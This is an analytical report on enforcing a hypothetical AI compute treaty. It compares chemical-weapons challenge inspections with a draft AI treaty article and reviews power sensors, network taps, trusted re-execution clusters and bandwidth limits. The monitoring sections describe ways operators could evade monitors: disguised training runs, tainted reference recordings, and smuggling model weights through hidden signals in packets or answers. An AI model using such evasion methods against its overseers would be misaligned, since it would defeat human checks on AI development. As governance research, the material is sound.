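The most detailed procedure for acting on suspicion is in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The request must identify the rule that the host may be breaking and include the information behind the suspicion. It goes to the head of the OPCW and to its Executive Council of 41 governments. The requester can withhold the exact location until the host is due its 12 hours' notice.

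The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and three quarters of all its members, or 31 governments, vote to stop it. The requester and the host may not vote. If both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can therefore let the inspection go ahead by abstaining.

Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, regulates what happens at the site. The state requesting the inspection draws a perimeter at least ten meters outside the buildings and fences it wants to include. If the host objects, it has to propose a perimeter that encloses all of the first. The two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, and if they don't agree, the host's perimeter applies. The host still has to give access to the area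 inside the requested perimeter within five days of the notice.

Meanwhile, the inspectors may work in a band up to 50 meters wide around the perimeter, where they watch the exits, take air and soil samples and point instruments inward. At a suspected data center, they could examine chillers, transformers and power lines to estimate how many chips the building could run.

The team cannot include citizens of the requesting state or the host. The requester may send an observer, who can advise the inspectors and stay in touch with an embassy. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report must mention the refusal. That report goes to every member state. The Council decides whether the host broke the rules and whether the requester abused its right to request an inspection. If the requester did, it may have to pay part of the cost.

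### Why no government has requested one

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* confirms that this was still true in early 2026.

Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and that Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Neither accuser requested an inspection. Tucker expected governments to hesitate to request one for political reasons, to protect their intelligence sources, and because the accused state might retaliate with its own request.

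Another reason came up in 2021, when 45 countries pressed Russia to explain the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. In RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step*, experts point out that inspectors can easily investigate a large weapons factory, but a laboratory can hide the production of a few doses. An accuser loses credibility if inspectors find nothing. To avoid that, it would need excellent intelligence on where to take samples, and Russia might work out from the places chosen who had supplied the intelligence.

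Governments have also involved the OPCW in less confrontational ways, sending its experts on special missions to Syria, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and other countries. Germany and Britain invited the experts themselves. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, the United States and its allies were confident enough in their intelligence to bomb Syria, but they did not request an inspection. The legal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have done so instead of bombing.

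In 2026 five European governments tried a milder step from the same article of the treaty. They had concluded that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, was killed with the toxin epibatidine. On 5 March they asked the Council to obtain a clarification from Russia, which had to provide it within ten days. Britain demanded comprehensive answers in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia replied on 13 March, and on 4 May France wrote to the OPCW about the exchange, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). A former OPCW official told Meduza that an inspection would probably achieve little, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and removed the traces.

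The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some governments from building secret weapons plants, but nobody can measure that. The record shows that such a right does not necessarily lead to inspections, even when the host cannot veto them.

Some obstacles would be smaller for data centers. A site with 10,000 chips has about 1,250 eight-chip servers, and its power and cooling equipment would remain even if trucks removed the servers overnight. But the risk of exposing a source would be just as great, and so would the risk of retaliation, because the United States and China each have sensitive sites that the other could name for inspection the next day.

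An inspectorate also has to keep a team ready for a request that may never come. As of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors. The Straits Times reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) that in November 2026 the organization was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because of unpaid American dues, and planned to pause operational activities in December.

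### Making it easier to start an inspection

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has a draft treaty on its website. Article X of the treaty covers whistleblowers, intelligence and challenge inspections by a new agency, the ISIA. The table compares Article X with the chemical weapons rules.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft Article X |
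|---|---|---|
| Who can start the process | Any member state | Any member state, or the agency's council after studying its own information |
| Role of the council | Three quarters of its members can stop the inspection | A majority must approve it |
| Time until the team gets in | Up to five days after the notice | 24 hours after the agency's call |
| Exit checks | Vehicles, but not people or private cars | Vehicles and people |
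| Choice of inspectors | The OPCW chooses from designated inspectors | The host and the requester must approve the team |
| Limit | None | 20 a year in each state's territory |

Article X would give inspectors faster access and let them search people for chips. It would also protect people who report hidden chips or undeclared data centers, and offer them asylum. A government could pass information to the agency privately and let the council act on it, which would reduce the need to accuse a rival in public.

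The voting rule, however, is worse than the Convention's. Suppose each council has 41 members, of whom 15 vote for an inspection, 10 vote against and 16 abstain to avoid offending a powerful host. The chemical inspection goes ahead because only 10 members voted to stop it. If Article X requires a majority of all members, the AI inspection falls six votes short. Negotiators could fix this by copying the Convention's rule.

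Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse anyone. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing. They argue that states have not used formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. That fits Syria, which Russia supported, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have not requested these inspections against any other country either.

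An automatic trigger would make a visit less insulting to the host, but false alarms could lead to many visits. If a network checked 400 sites every month and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, inspectors would make 48 visits a year even if no site had violated the treaty. At 5 percent, they would make 240. A host that knew the trigger's thresholds could also try to stay just below them. Automatic triggers seem most useful for declared sites, which supply regular data. An inspectorate would still depend on governments and whistleblowers for information about undeclared sites.

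### Three visits or seven

Article X's limit of 20 inspections resembles the quota disputed in the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three visits a year to investigate suspicious tremors and the United States wanted seven. Daley, who recounts the dispute in War on the Rocks, notes that the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording.

According to Daley, each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. Neither came from a seismologist's calculation. More inspections would have given the United States more assurance but also more opportunities to spy. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty the governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind for which they would have needed inspectors.

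Arithmetic alone could not have settled the dispute, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments record 50 unexplained tremors a year, and one is a secret test. Three random inspections have a 6 percent chance of finding the test, and seven have a 14 percent chance. If analysts can rule out 40 of the tremors, the chances rise to 30 and 70 percent. The value of a quota therefore depends on how far intelligence services can narrow the list of suspicious events.

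This also applies to AI. If any one of 1,325 data centers could be violating the treaty, 20 random inspections would have a 1.5 percent chance of reaching it. If intelligence had narrowed the list to 25, the chance would be 80 percent. A quota also discourages requests, because a government that uses an inspection on a weak suspicion may not have one left when it has a stronger suspicion later.

### Inspectors need an address

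Inspectors can visit only sites that someone has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a chip-based treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and detecting hidden capacity. They conclude that detection is the first of these to fail as the compute threshold falls, because smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to consider.

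Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which had located only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips in its count, since knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch could not trace about 4.5 million of the chips to one of the major owners. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

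They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would need about a gigawatt of power, which would be extremely hard to conceal, so many small clusters are the more realistic danger.

Satellites are good at finding large sites. In one test, an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts, the power demand of about 10,000 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites are easier to recognize mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 chips needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

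The 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out with full confidence. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, and a host can generate its own. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment have to be near the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

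This matters more when the forbidden runs are smaller. At the assumed speed, 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days, so satellite monitoring may start to fail at about that limit. The draft superintelligence agreement, with its limit of 10^24 operations, would depend much more on other sources.

Even if inspectors find no violations in any suspected building, there could still be violations in buildings that nobody suspected. This problem could shrink over time if all new chips went straight into monitored facilities, because hidden sites would be left with aging chips.

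### How much an alarm proves

When inspectors do reach a suspicious site, they may find something odd without being sure what it means. How seriously they should take it depends on how likely a violation was before the visit, how likely the inspection is to detect a real violation, and how likely it is to raise a false alarm at a compliant site.

Suppose these are 5 percent, 80 percent and 5 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a violation after an alarm is

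(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.46

Out of 1,000 such sites, 50 would be violating the treaty, and inspectors would flag 40 of them. They would also flag about 48 of the 950 compliant sites, so slightly more than half of all flags would be false. If an inspection finds nothing suspicious, the probability of a violation at that site falls from 5 percent to 1.1 percent.

If a second inspection also raises an alarm, the probability rises from 46 to 93 percent. If it is clean, the probability falls to 15 percent, which is still three times as high as before the first inspection. These figures assume that the two inspections make errors independently. An unusual cable that misled the first team may well mislead the next one, so the follow-up should use a different kind of evidence.

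When an inspection is unlikely to detect a violation, neither an alarm nor a clean visit provides much evidence. If inspectors detect a forbidden workload only 10 percent of the time and the false alarm rate is still 5 percent, the probability of a violation is 9.5 percent after an alarm and 4.7 percent after a clean visit. A government that announces such a clean visit has learned almost nothing about whether the host complied.

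Governments also differ in how strongly they suspect cheating to begin with. A rival that put the chance of cheating at 30 percent before the alarm in the first example would now put it at 87 percent, while a neutral country that started at 2 percent would put it at 25 percent. They can disagree in good faith about what to do. More precise inspections would bring their estimates closer together. If the false alarm rate were 1 percent instead of 5, the neutral country would put the chance at 62 percent.

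### From a question to a pause

If an alarm has a 46 percent chance of reflecting real cheating, a full penalty would punish an honest host slightly more often than a cheating one, but ignoring the alarm would be reckless. Baker and colleagues propose responses that become more severe as the doubt persists.

The mildest response to a suspicion is a request for clarification. Inspectors might ask why a hall uses more power than its listed chips need, and the host might produce a receipt for new pumps. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from all parties to handle such questions. A commission that meets regularly can settle small discrepancies before they reach politicians.

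If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors can investigate the site, company or employees more thoroughly than would be practical everywhere. For example, they might examine 2,995 chips instead of 299, or interview everyone who worked in the hall that month. This disrupts the host's operations, which gives hosts a reason to keep good records.

The next step is to use methods that the treaty would not normally allow. A test on a trusted cluster could release more than its usual short result. People could also read the secret records, first the host's own employees and then, if necessary, the inspectors, who would read the host's code. By then the host has given up much of the secrecy it negotiated for, so the treaty should specify who may authorize these methods and for which records.

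In extreme cases the other side could demand that the host switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would stop a forbidden run on declared chips, but not one at an undiscovered site. It would also be expensive. At $30,000 per chip and a four-year life, 100,000 idle chips lose about $2 million in value a day, and the lost business would probably cost more.

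Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability. These would deter a state from committing many ambiguous violations that together amount to a serious one. They might be hard to justify politically, because a government would eventually have to punish a state that may be innocent.

Taking these steps one after another could take too long. Under the Convention's time limits, a clarification followed by a challenge inspection at an undeclared site could take about 24 days, from the request for clarification to the preliminary report. The example site with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 29 days. If somebody became suspicious after the first week, the run would be over before governments had read the report.

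The Convention does not require a state to ask for clarification first, and an AI treaty should not either. The treaty could also allow a short, narrow pause at an early stage. Switching off one hall of 10,000 chips for a week would cost about $1.4 million in lost chip value. A common fund could compensate a host that turned out to be innocent, and the pause could end automatically unless inspectors found more evidence. Honest governments might accept such a pause far more easily than an open-ended shutdown.

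### When the host refuses

A refusal is also evidence of cheating, but its strength depends on how often honest hosts refuse. If a cheating host would refuse inspectors 60 percent of the time and an honest one 10 percent, a refusal raises an initial 5 percent probability of cheating to 24 percent. If honest hosts refuse 30 percent of the time, the probability rises to only 9.5 percent.

Honest hosts can have several reasons to refuse inspectors. Iraq was protecting its leader's security in the 1990s, and Iran barred experienced inspectors in a political dispute. A host may fear spying, or be embarrassed by how few of its chips work. National law can also limit access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, and a private data center operator might insist on a warrant.

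A host can use managed access to protect a genuine secret, so a complete refusal is harder to excuse than a partial one. If the host rejects every form of managed access, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways to deal with refusal. Governments could presume that a host that refuses to cooperate is guilty of the suspected violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make refusal itself a violation. The second option seems the better basis for a first response, because governments could react to the undisputed refusal without having to agree on what is inside the building. They could reserve the presumption of guilt for hosts that keep refusing after the inspectorate has offered alternatives.

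The end of New START inspections shows how an innocent interruption can become a political one. In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused the visits because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both sides had the same reason to pause, so the interruption was not evidence of cheating. In August 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally but temporarily withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. Russia then postponed a meeting on resuming the visits, which was due to take place in Cairo that November.

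In January 2023 the US State Department told Congress that Russia was violating its duty under New START to admit inspectors. It said that without inspections it was less able to verify that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads, but it did not conclude that Russia had exceeded the limit. On 21 February President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. Inspections had still not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after they stopped.

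During those years the United States still had satellites and other intelligence, but it could no longer open a missile's front end and count the warheads. An AI treaty could reduce the risk of such a drift by ending every pause in inspections on a fixed date unless both sides renew it, and by requiring video checks or other substitutes during the pause. These rules would help when both governments want the visits to resume and are arguing only about flights and visas, but not when one government has decided to end them.

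## Combining inspections with technical monitoring

A treaty that limits how chips are used, and not only how many there are, needs both inspectors and monitoring instruments. Even a permanent team of inspectors in the server hall cannot see what the chips are computing. Instruments alone are not enough either, just as satellites could not replace the inspectors who counted warheads under New START.

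Instruments should do the work that has to run continuously, such as measuring power or recording network traffic. They should also do the checks that would otherwise require a foreign inspector to read secret code. People still have to install the instruments, trace cables and make sure nothing bypasses a sensor. People also have to check seals, take randomly chosen units away for examination and find out what caused an alarm.

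### Security features inside the chips

A chip's security features could give the most detailed record of its work. These features include secure boot, signed logs and confidential computing. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change, and signs a statement identifying the program. Two governments could agree on a safety test, and the host could run it on a secret model inside the protected area. The inspectorate would receive the score without seeing the model.

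Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon, but they doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state. Researchers have published attacks that use physical access to defeat some confidential-computing hardware, so protecting the site still matters.

It also matters who made the chip. Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, cites research on how a factory could sabotage a chip without adding circuitry, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Inspectors who take random chips to a laboratory might therefore catch later tampering but miss sabotage at the factory. Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to build complex chips that two rival states would both trust.

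For existing chips, Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, saves snapshots of its memory and compares them with the declared workload. An enclosure around both could destroy the chip if someone tampered. They estimated in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in under two years, but technicians would then have to install it in each server. If a pair of technicians needed an hour per server, five pairs working around the clock would take 104 days to finish a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers.

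### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps on the cables between chips could record training directly, but these cables carry so much data that Cankaya expects the taps to record only random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, is still studying whether the fastest optical signals can be split for tapping under realistic conditions.

Taps at the edge of a site handle much less data. They can make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out, but they cannot stop the computation itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for the site's edge that contains no processor both sides have to trust.

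All traffic in and out passes through the gateway, which computes a hash of each group of data packets. The inspectorate receives only the hashes, which would expose any later change to the host's records. A glass splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the host a copy of everything the inspectorate receives, so the host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has leaked.

The gateway also has to prevent the operator from hiding messages in the packets' technical labels or timing. It overwrites the labels with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

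The researchers have simulated the gateway in software but not built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a single 100-gigabit link. They cite existing equipment that does parts of the job at full speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' pay for a small engineering team.

Even with a perfect gateway, an operator could hide information in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these variations could carry 0.1 bits per token (a word fragment). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, that would come to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip is serving users and the operator manipulates every answer. If the computation is made exactly repeatable, running it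 again will reveal any manipulation.

The gateway is also worthless if data can leave the building by another route. Inspectors have to confirm that every data cable runs through the gateway, and they need sensors to look for hidden radio links or signals on the power lines. They also have to examine the splitters, though these are simple enough to check under a microscope.

### Sensors on the power supply

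A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable can measure the current without relying on the chip's software. In 2025, such readings did not yet reliably reveal the type of workload, but two experiments from late 2026 suggest that they now do, at least for single chips.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a sensor on one Nvidia H200 chip and made 1,610 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on 930 ordinary recordings distinguished training, answering users and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

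The other 680 recordings contained training that the researchers had disguised in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, but an extra rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. A state with time to study the detector might find a better disguise.

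*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the current supplied to an H200 GPU during permitted work, then used software to flag any current that looked different. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

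The false alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was active for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. With so little data, the true rate while serving users could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on thousands of chips at once, which a large training run should cause. Nobody has tested this, since both experiments used a single chip. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

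Kimpson also shows how much his method depends on a visit. When the reference recording left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which inspectors would notice. In another test, the software set its alarm threshold using work that was missing from the rest of the recording. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Forbidden work slipped into the recording can make the monitor fail in the same way, with no false alarms to alert inspectors.

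Inspectors therefore have to be present when the host makes the recording, and check that the chip is running only the work the host has declared. One session is not enough, because a monitor based on a short recording from one day flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Inspectors should also return with a known training workload and check that the monitor flags it. Even then, an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless.

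### How much computing a power meter can miss

Identifying the type of work is a different problem from measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power meter could miss, even if the meter were perfect. The difficulty is that the energy needed for one operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls. The most that an operator could hide within the energy budget is

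hidden operations = [(r_max − r_min) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here C is the number of declared operations, r_max and r_min are the most and least energy each could plausibly take, ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy used by cooling and other overhead, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. Suppose the host declares 100 units of work at 0.8 to 1.2 joules each, hidden work takes 0.8 joules a unit, and the overhead is known exactly. An honest host might use 120 joules, so the inspectors have to accept a reading of 120 joules. A cheating host might do the declared work with only 80 joules and use the other 40 for 50 hidden units. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the chips have free.

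Measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips put the worst case for hidden work at 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. The tightest restrictions considered, which included re-running the declared work under known conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059.

Even 5.9 percent is a lot at a big site. If it also applied to the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, which have a combined rated speed of 10^20 operations a second, a hidden run of 10^26 operations could finish in about 196 days. The 5.9 percent is an upper limit that a real cheater might not reach, but inspectors still should not rely on a power meter alone to enforce a compute threshold. The meter's total also doesn't show whether the declared work took place, so someone has to rerun a sample of that work to check.

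### Running the work again

If inspectors want to check a chatbot's answer, the host gives the trusted cluster the model, the question and the recorded answer. If the cluster runs the model on the same question and gets a different answer, the record may be false.

The comparison works best if the results match exactly. This is difficult because chips round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different results. Cankaya would have the host record the chip type, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. He has reproduced the arithmetic of a small model, Qwen3 4B, exactly in software, and says that answers to users can generally be repeated under fixed conditions.

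The rivals also need a cluster that neither can manipulate. Cankaya proposes at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, which release a result only if they all agree. Each group can do the heavy computation on ordinary fast AI chips that nobody has to trust. A simple device sends these chips the question but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip lacks the answer it would need to fake. Inspectors and hosts would have to guard the cluster together.

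The sampling formula for chips applies here too, so a small cluster can check a large site. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, and 11,000 checks that find no violations give 95 percent confidence that at most 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. But 0.028 percent of 17 billion is almost five million, so the sample could easily miss a few thousand dangerous requests, though it would catch widespread misuse.

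That example uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the host prove it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. This would make a trusted cluster unnecessary. But proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took more than 13 minutes on an A100, and the method cannot yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly. Cankaya treats it as a backup plan.

Training is harder to check than answers to users. Each training step depends on the ones before it, so the host would have to save the model's state often enough for inspectors to restart training partway through. A commenter on Cankaya's design also objected that training software does not produce repeatable results by default. In the same discussion, Cankaya suggested starting with checks on answers to users and examinations of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That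 may be realistic, but it would initially leave a treaty on training runs without one of its most important checks.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Bandwidth limits are the simplest of these methods because they prevent large training runs instead of recognizing them. Scher and Thiergart think dividing a site into the 128-chip pods described earlier would take only minor changes to existing technology.

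Rough figures show why it could work. If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes, the pod sends out about one megabyte of answers a second. Training a model with 100 billion parameters across several pods might require them to exchange 200 gigabytes after every step. At one megabyte a second, each exchange would take more than two days, and training takes many thousands of steps.

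But the limit has to be tight. Chatbot services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. Allowing for that would raise the limit to roughly 52 megabytes a second and cut the time for each exchange to about an hour. At that rate, if a new training method needed a thousandth of the data, an exchange would take about four seconds. Operators should add the formatting outside the pod, and negotiators should review the limit whenever training methods change.

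At the speed assumed earlier, a pod of 128 chips would need 62 years for a run of 10^26 operations, but only 226 days for 10^24. Pods of this size suit a treaty with a high threshold. With a lower threshold, inspectors would need smaller pods or some way to check what each pod is doing.

### One complete design

Cankaya's overview, a working draft, combines several of these methods in one system for two rival states. Nobody has built the whole system. He wants it to be installable in existing data centers within weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of what the monitored hardware costs, preferably less than 1 percent.

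Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. The question enters a monitored group of a few hundred chips through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap captures both in a stream of data, which it does not interpret, and sends hashes of the stream to the inspectorate for storage. The host keeps the readable data and writes an index of what each part of the stream contained. The host is now committed to one account of what happened, although the inspectorate knows nothing about the question or the answer.

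Later, the inspectorate picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice to the trusted cluster over a one-way link. The cluster is inside the host's data center, so secret data does not leave the building even in encrypted form. The host enters the matching data. Each group of computers then checks it against the hashes, re-runs the work and looks for violations, such as a model not approved under the treaty.

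If the computers agree that nothing is wrong, only a short confirmation leaves the site, listing the hashes they checked. If they find a violation, the result identifies the suspicious hashes. If they disagree, nothing is released and an investigation begins. A host that cannot produce data matching the hashes fails the check.

The design does much more to limit what inspectors learn than to reduce the need for them. Guards or sensors have to watch the perimeter, the cables, everyone who enters and every device those people touch. Inspectors also examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, but considers physical monitoring of the site necessary for the foreseeable future.

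Cankaya argues that the system does not have to be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat must avoid detection every time. Readers replied that this works only if an alarm is good evidence of cheating. Cankaya would use AI programs to judge whether a request was for a forbidden purpose, and these programs make mistakes. If they raise too many false alarms, inspectors may learn to ignore them, and could then dismiss a real violation as another error. This seems the most serious objection to the design, because better cables and seals would not fix the problem. The objection is much weaker when the programs check a simple rule, such as whether a model is on an approved list.

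The design also does not cover undeclared sites, and it has trouble with training runs shared between data centers because so much data flows between them. Development is at an early stage. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first version, which would add devices to existing data centers and use a separate cluster for checking. They were still planning small demonstrations.

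### Do instruments solve the secrecy problem?

Instruments can reduce how much inspectors see. An inspector who receives hashes learns far less than one who reads logs. But the host has to consider what else the people who designed and built each device might have made it record or send.

A power sensor that detects forbidden training might also help to steal a permitted model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, and even users' text. In their own tests, Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their software worked almost as well with 1/256 as many samples. A treaty might therefore reduce the risk by requiring a slower sensor, although they did not test how much less it would reveal.

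A monitoring device can also do damage. If all traffic runs through one gateway, anyone who can disable it can cut the data center off from its customers. A passive splitter is safer in this respect because it has no software to attack. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet network taps and sensors extensively and restrict what these devices can do. Buying several identical devices and taking some apart would work for vetting sensors, but probably not for a cluster full of advanced chips.

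The trusted cluster carries the greatest risk, because there the inspectorate's computers handle the host's model weights. Cankaya points out that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A malicious device could, for example, report a deliberate error as a signal, so the two sides would have to agree on how many errors they will tolerate. But the cluster might fill only three racks, which a host can guard much more carefully than a whole data center.

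Monitoring instruments still put the host's secrets at risk, but they can concentrate most of that risk in a few places that both sides can watch. This is a gain if the devices work as designed. If one is secretly altered, it could reveal more of the host's secrets than an inspector walking through the site would see.

### People first

Scher and Thiergart would rely first on physical access. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about instruments, although they expect that states could circumvent both on-chip and off-chip methods until substantial research is done.

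Scher and Thiergart's plan is better for a treaty signed soon, provided that the treaty limits things people can check, such as the number of chips or the connections between pods. The experiments of 2026 are encouraging, but they tested one chip in a laboratory, which doesn't show that the methods would work on 100,000 chips in a rival's data center.

If neither inspectors nor instruments give enough assurance, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch the chips off and inspectors verify that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip computes, but switching it off costs the owner far more.

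Inspectors cannot be everywhere when there are many sites. For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with remote location checks and following up with video or a visit when something looks wrong. A treaty could do the same for small sites once chips can reliably prove their identity.

The table applies this reasoning to six situations, though many real cases will fit more than one row. Where trust is low and secrecy is high, inspectors can take the lead in checking hardware and cables while a trusted cluster handles the secret records. Old chips spread over many small sites are the hardest case, because they need the most attention from inspectors and there are too few inspectors. Moving those chips into fewer buildings or switching them off may be the only good options.

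| Situation | Role of inspection | Why | Instruments to use with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chips without security features | Lead | The chips cannot provide trustworthy records, so people have to count them and fit outside devices | Bandwidth limits, power sensors and network taps |
| New chips with security features | Support | Chips can prove their identity and sign logs, but people must still look for tampering | On-chip logs, checked against power readings and re-run samples |
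| Low trust between the parties | Lead | Each side will suspect the other's devices, while both can check cables, seals and switched-off chips | Simple devices that both sides can take apart |
| High secrecy at the site | Support | People should stay away from code and data, but must guard the boundary and witness the installation of devices | Hashes, a trusted cluster and slow power sensors |
| Few large sites | Lead | Permanent teams are affordable and can protect the instruments | The full set, including a trusted cluster at each site |
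| Many small sites | Backstop | There are too few inspectors for frequent visits, so they go where a check fails and to a random sample | Remote location checks, requests for random chips and video |
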